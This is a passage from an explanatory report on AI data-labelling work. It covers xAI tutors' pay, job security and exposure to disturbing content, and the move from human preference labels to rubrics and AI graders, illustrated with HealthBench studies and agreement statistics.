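That advertisement offers $35 to $75 an hour. A year earlier the range was $45 to $100, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). Both are far above the $15 median in the American union's survey of data workers. But the advertisement that led Katya to Mercor, quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, promised $45 an hour or more. So the higher pay probably depends more on the skills required than on the employer. In another advertisement, xAI says part-time tutors get no benefits.

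Job security has been poor at xAI. The company added about 700 people to the team between February and September 2025. On a Friday night that September, it emailed its generalist tutors about a reduction and laid off at least 500 workers (Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators*, 2025, citing Business Insider). That weekend, it announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. It made further cuts in March 2026, and by June it had paused specialist hiring, partly because its human resources department could not keep up with candidates (Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*). An undated xAI advertisement describes a full-time job expected to last about six months. These tutors' jobs seem to have been little more secure than those of a vendor's contractors, though a developer with steadier plans might keep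 its staff longer.

Employment did not protect them from disturbing material either. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from February 2026, describes a waiver that xAI gave its human data team in spring 2025, warning that the content might be "disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". xAI had previously advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but two people said the rule had changed by that summer. One employee was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and another's team regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations, sometimes including depictions of sexual violence. xAI did not respond to the Post's questions. Futurism's *Grok's Populi* reports that twelve current and former workers told Business Insider they regularly encountered explicit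 material, including AI-generated material involving child sexual abuse.

Exposure rose because xAI embraced sexual content to make Grok more popular. Sama, whatever its reasons, was able to cancel its contracts with OpenAI, while a tutor who objects to her employer's product can ask for other work or resign. The waiver probably doesn't relieve xAI of responsibility, since American employers generally can't make workers sign away workers' compensation, but a worker could claim it only after being injured.

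The problem of many hands can persist under a single owner. Safety staff at the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, told the Post that they struggled to find out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

When the work is done in-house, employees may find it hard to refuse a request for their personal data, because it comes from the company that decides whether they keep their jobs. In early 2026 xAI asked employees for their own tax returns as training data and promised $420 in exchange. Two months later it had not paid, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026).

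Much less is publicly known about labellers who work directly for OpenAI. OpenAI's Project Mercury recruits former investment bankers to produce financial training material, which the newsletter The Deep View discusses as a possible move to cut out vendors. Experts recruited directly are not necessarily employees, and there is no reliable evidence on whether they are better off than a vendor's experts.

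### From written principles to rubrics

In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, an early method for replacing human safety labels with a model's judgements. Its "constitution" was a short list of principles in plain English, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer.

1. **Revision.** A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers.
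2. **Comparison.** The retrained model wrote two answers to a request. A second model read both, together with a principle, and estimated which answer fitted it better. If it gave answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.2, rescaling the two to add up to one produced a label that favoured A by 75 to 25.
3. **Training.** Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores to adjust the main model, much as OpenAI had done with human labels for InstructGPT.

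People still labelled answers for helpfulness and supplied many of the harmful requests. But nobody had to compare large numbers of harmful answers, and outsiders could read the principles. Anthropic's researchers had chosen those principles, so the model stood in for labellers who would have applied the designers' views, which Coyne calls extension.

A broad principle leaves most of the decision to the model that applies it, while a rubric leaves less. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, structured, separable and individually verifiable. OpenAI's rule-based rewards were an early version of rubrics for safety.

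*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has 5,000 questions and 49,184 criteria that physicians wrote for individual questions. Another 8,053 entries come from a set of 34 shared criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader checks whether an answer meets each one, adds up the points and divides by the maximum available. Developers can also use rubrics to train models in this way. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and developers use those scores instead of a reward model's.

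### How one wrong criterion spreads

An expert thinking of American users might write a rubric for replies to people who mention suicide, and the developer might also apply it to users in Kenya.

| Criterion | Points | Reply with a Kenyan number | Reply with an American number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's distress | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks about immediate danger | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the American crisis line | 3 | 0 | 3 |
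| Score | 10 | 70% | 100% |

If the developer uses 1,000 such prompts and the model writes 16 answers to each, the bad criterion affects 16,000 scores in a single pass through the data, each time favouring the phone number that the user cannot call.

One wrong preference label does far less harm. Suppose the developer has 100 human comparisons of such replies, and labellers preferred the reply with the Kenyan number in 90 of them. If one of those 90 labels had gone the other way, that reply's lead in the reward model would fall from 2.20 to 2.09, and it would still score higher. A misleading guideline can also lead human labellers to make the same error, but a labeller in Nairobi might notice that the number was useless, while the grader checks only whether the number is there.

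A mistake in a criterion written for a single question affects only the scores for that question, while a mistake in one of HealthBench's shared criteria can affect many more, since each appears about 237 times on average. Rubric mistakes are cheaper to fix than bad preference labels because a developer can correct the rubric once and have the AI grader rescore everything, whereas people have to redo the labels. A model already trained on the bad scores would still need retraining.

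Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested a subtler fault in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Some criteria combine several requirements. If a criterion offers 6 points for doing "at least one" of three things, an answer that does one of them gets all 6. If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same answer gets only 2. If the original criterion instead demands "all" three things, an answer that does two gets nothing before the split and 4 points after it.

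Dixit and Hosseini split the bundles and had the same grader score the same answers again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and grader, on conversations with an "at least one" bundle, and rose by 19 on those with an "all" bundle. This is good evidence that the rubric's structure caused the changes, because a grader that had only become stricter would have lowered both sets of scores. Across all the conversations that six models answered, splitting every bundle lowered average scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and left the models' ranking unchanged.

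That is reassuring for ranking models but less so for training, which compares one model's answers to the same prompt. In training, a bundle could determine which answer the developer reinforces, though the study didn't test this. The study also doesn't show that the original scoring was wrong, since a physician may have meant that any one of three actions would be enough.

Nobody has a reliable count of such faults. Dixit and Hosseini used five AI models to look for them, and the share of criteria flagged as bundled ranged from 11 to 30 per cent. A majority of the five flagged 56 per cent as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. The models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty but well on whether answers met the criteria, so AI graders may apply a rubric consistently yet be little help in judging whether it is good. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*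 (2026) reports a more controlled test, which planted known faults in 60 expert-written rubrics to learn which measurements reveal them.

If AI wrote the rubrics as well, developers would have one less thing to buy from vendors, but the results so far are discouraging. Chen and colleagues cite a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of leading AI judges by 27 per cent on average. The model-written rubrics favoured surface features such as format and length, and neglected safety limits. In another study they cite, crude automatic rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6 per cent with no rubric to 42.9 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may write better rubrics.

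A grader can also misapply a sound criterion. In one case in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because it matched the language of the user's prompt. Physicians also disagree about whether answers meet HealthBench's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that about 82 per cent of the variation in their judgements remained unexplained after accounting for who was judging and which criterion they applied. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary lapses.

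When a rubric produces a bad model, the developer, the vendor's expert and the supplier of the grader can blame one another. The developer can usually find the fault if it has kept the grader's verdict on every criterion. It asks a second expert whether a poor answer met the criterion. If the grader marked the criterion as met and the expert disagrees, the fault is probably in the grader; if the expert agrees, it is probably in the criterion. The grader cannot be held accountable, so the developer that chose it has to explain what went wrong.

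### How AI graders compare with people

On small samples, AI graders agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot answers broke particular rules. They agreed with the AI grader 86.7 per cent of the time and with one another 88.9 per cent of the time. With only 90 answers, that two-point gap could easily be due to chance. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports similar agreement on 80 examples, with AI graders and people giving identical severity scores about 85 per cent of the time.

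*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared three people with three AI models. All six used the same detailed definitions, one of them over 300 lines long, to judge whether the user in each of 392 conversations was trying to cause or obtain harm.

| Category | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
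|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The difference is large for non-violent crime but comes to about two conversations for harassment. Berlin and Swanda found that people often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, or reacted to alarming words without working through the definition. They argue that such definitions are too long for a person to keep in mind, and that retraining labellers after every revision would cost too much.

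This is an advantage when the task is to apply a company's rule. But the study measures consistency, and three models can share the same misreading. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco, which sells filters for harmful AI content and so has an interest in the method. Their best use of the models may be to treat disagreement between models from different companies as a sign that the definition has a gap. On real ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the detailed version cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. A developer could test a guideline this way before sending it to human labellers.

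Other results are less favourable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two AI graders gave conflicting labels to between 10 and 20 per cent of examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. This fits the agreement rates of about 87 per cent, which imply disagreement on about 13 per cent of answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit violence. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), several older open graders were often close to chance when judging outputs from attempts to break a model.

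An average agreement rate can therefore mislead a developer about the cases that matter most. The developer needs separate figures for each kind of harm, and for attacks and ordinary use.

### What people still do

Demand has moved from simple ranking towards material for AI graders, such as the rubrics and ideal answers that Katya's first project produced. Among the other labellers interviewed for the report that ifeng translated, some graded rubrics or spelled out every step of the reasoning behind an ideal answer. Some wrote "stumpers", requests that the current model cannot handle. Others spent days role-playing a company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres, and produced a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts that could later be used to test a model. People still do some ordinary judging. On her second project, Katya rated real users' conversations with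 a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

No industry-wide figures show whether exposure to harmful material has fallen, though it rose at xAI. AI graders could reduce it a great deal. If a grader settles 95 per cent of a million passages, people read only 50,000. But if the developer then checks 20 times as many passages, people read as many as before, and the ones left to them are the hard cases. Some of the exposure has also moved to other tasks, because people have to write the attacks and check the graders. *IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual people label 3,000 model outputs to validate GPT-4o's safety labels in South Asian languages.

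### Why outside labellers are still useful

An AI grader usually gives a single verdict, even when people would give several. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES, a dataset in which 173 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 72 responses to each question. With that many responses, a developer can estimate a 60–40 split to within about 11 percentage points, or 16 points within one country. A developer that wants to know how people in India see an answer needs to ask them, and outside vendors can reach them more easily than a small in-house team can.

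Outsiders may also be less inclined to share the developer's views. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* quoted four xAI workers in early 2025 as saying that the company's training methods appeared to heavily favour right-wing beliefs. One of them thought the process was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. xAI did not respond, and four workers' accounts cannot establish what the company intended. But a developer that recruits, trains and dismisses its own labellers can select people who agree with it. Using a vendor only partly solves this, because a vendor that wants the next contract has a reason to please the developer. The vendor would be a stronger check if it reported to someone other than the team that trained the model.

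The clearest reason to keep buying human labels is to test AI graders, which takes few labels. About 290 are enough to tell a grader that is wrong 5 per cent of the time from one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction. This assumes that the human labels are right and that people made them without AI. One retail expert in ifeng's report began asking chatbots how to write questions that would defeat them after her time for each task was cut from eight hours to three and a half. Because a test needs only a few hundred labels, a developer can afford to pay people for all the time they need.
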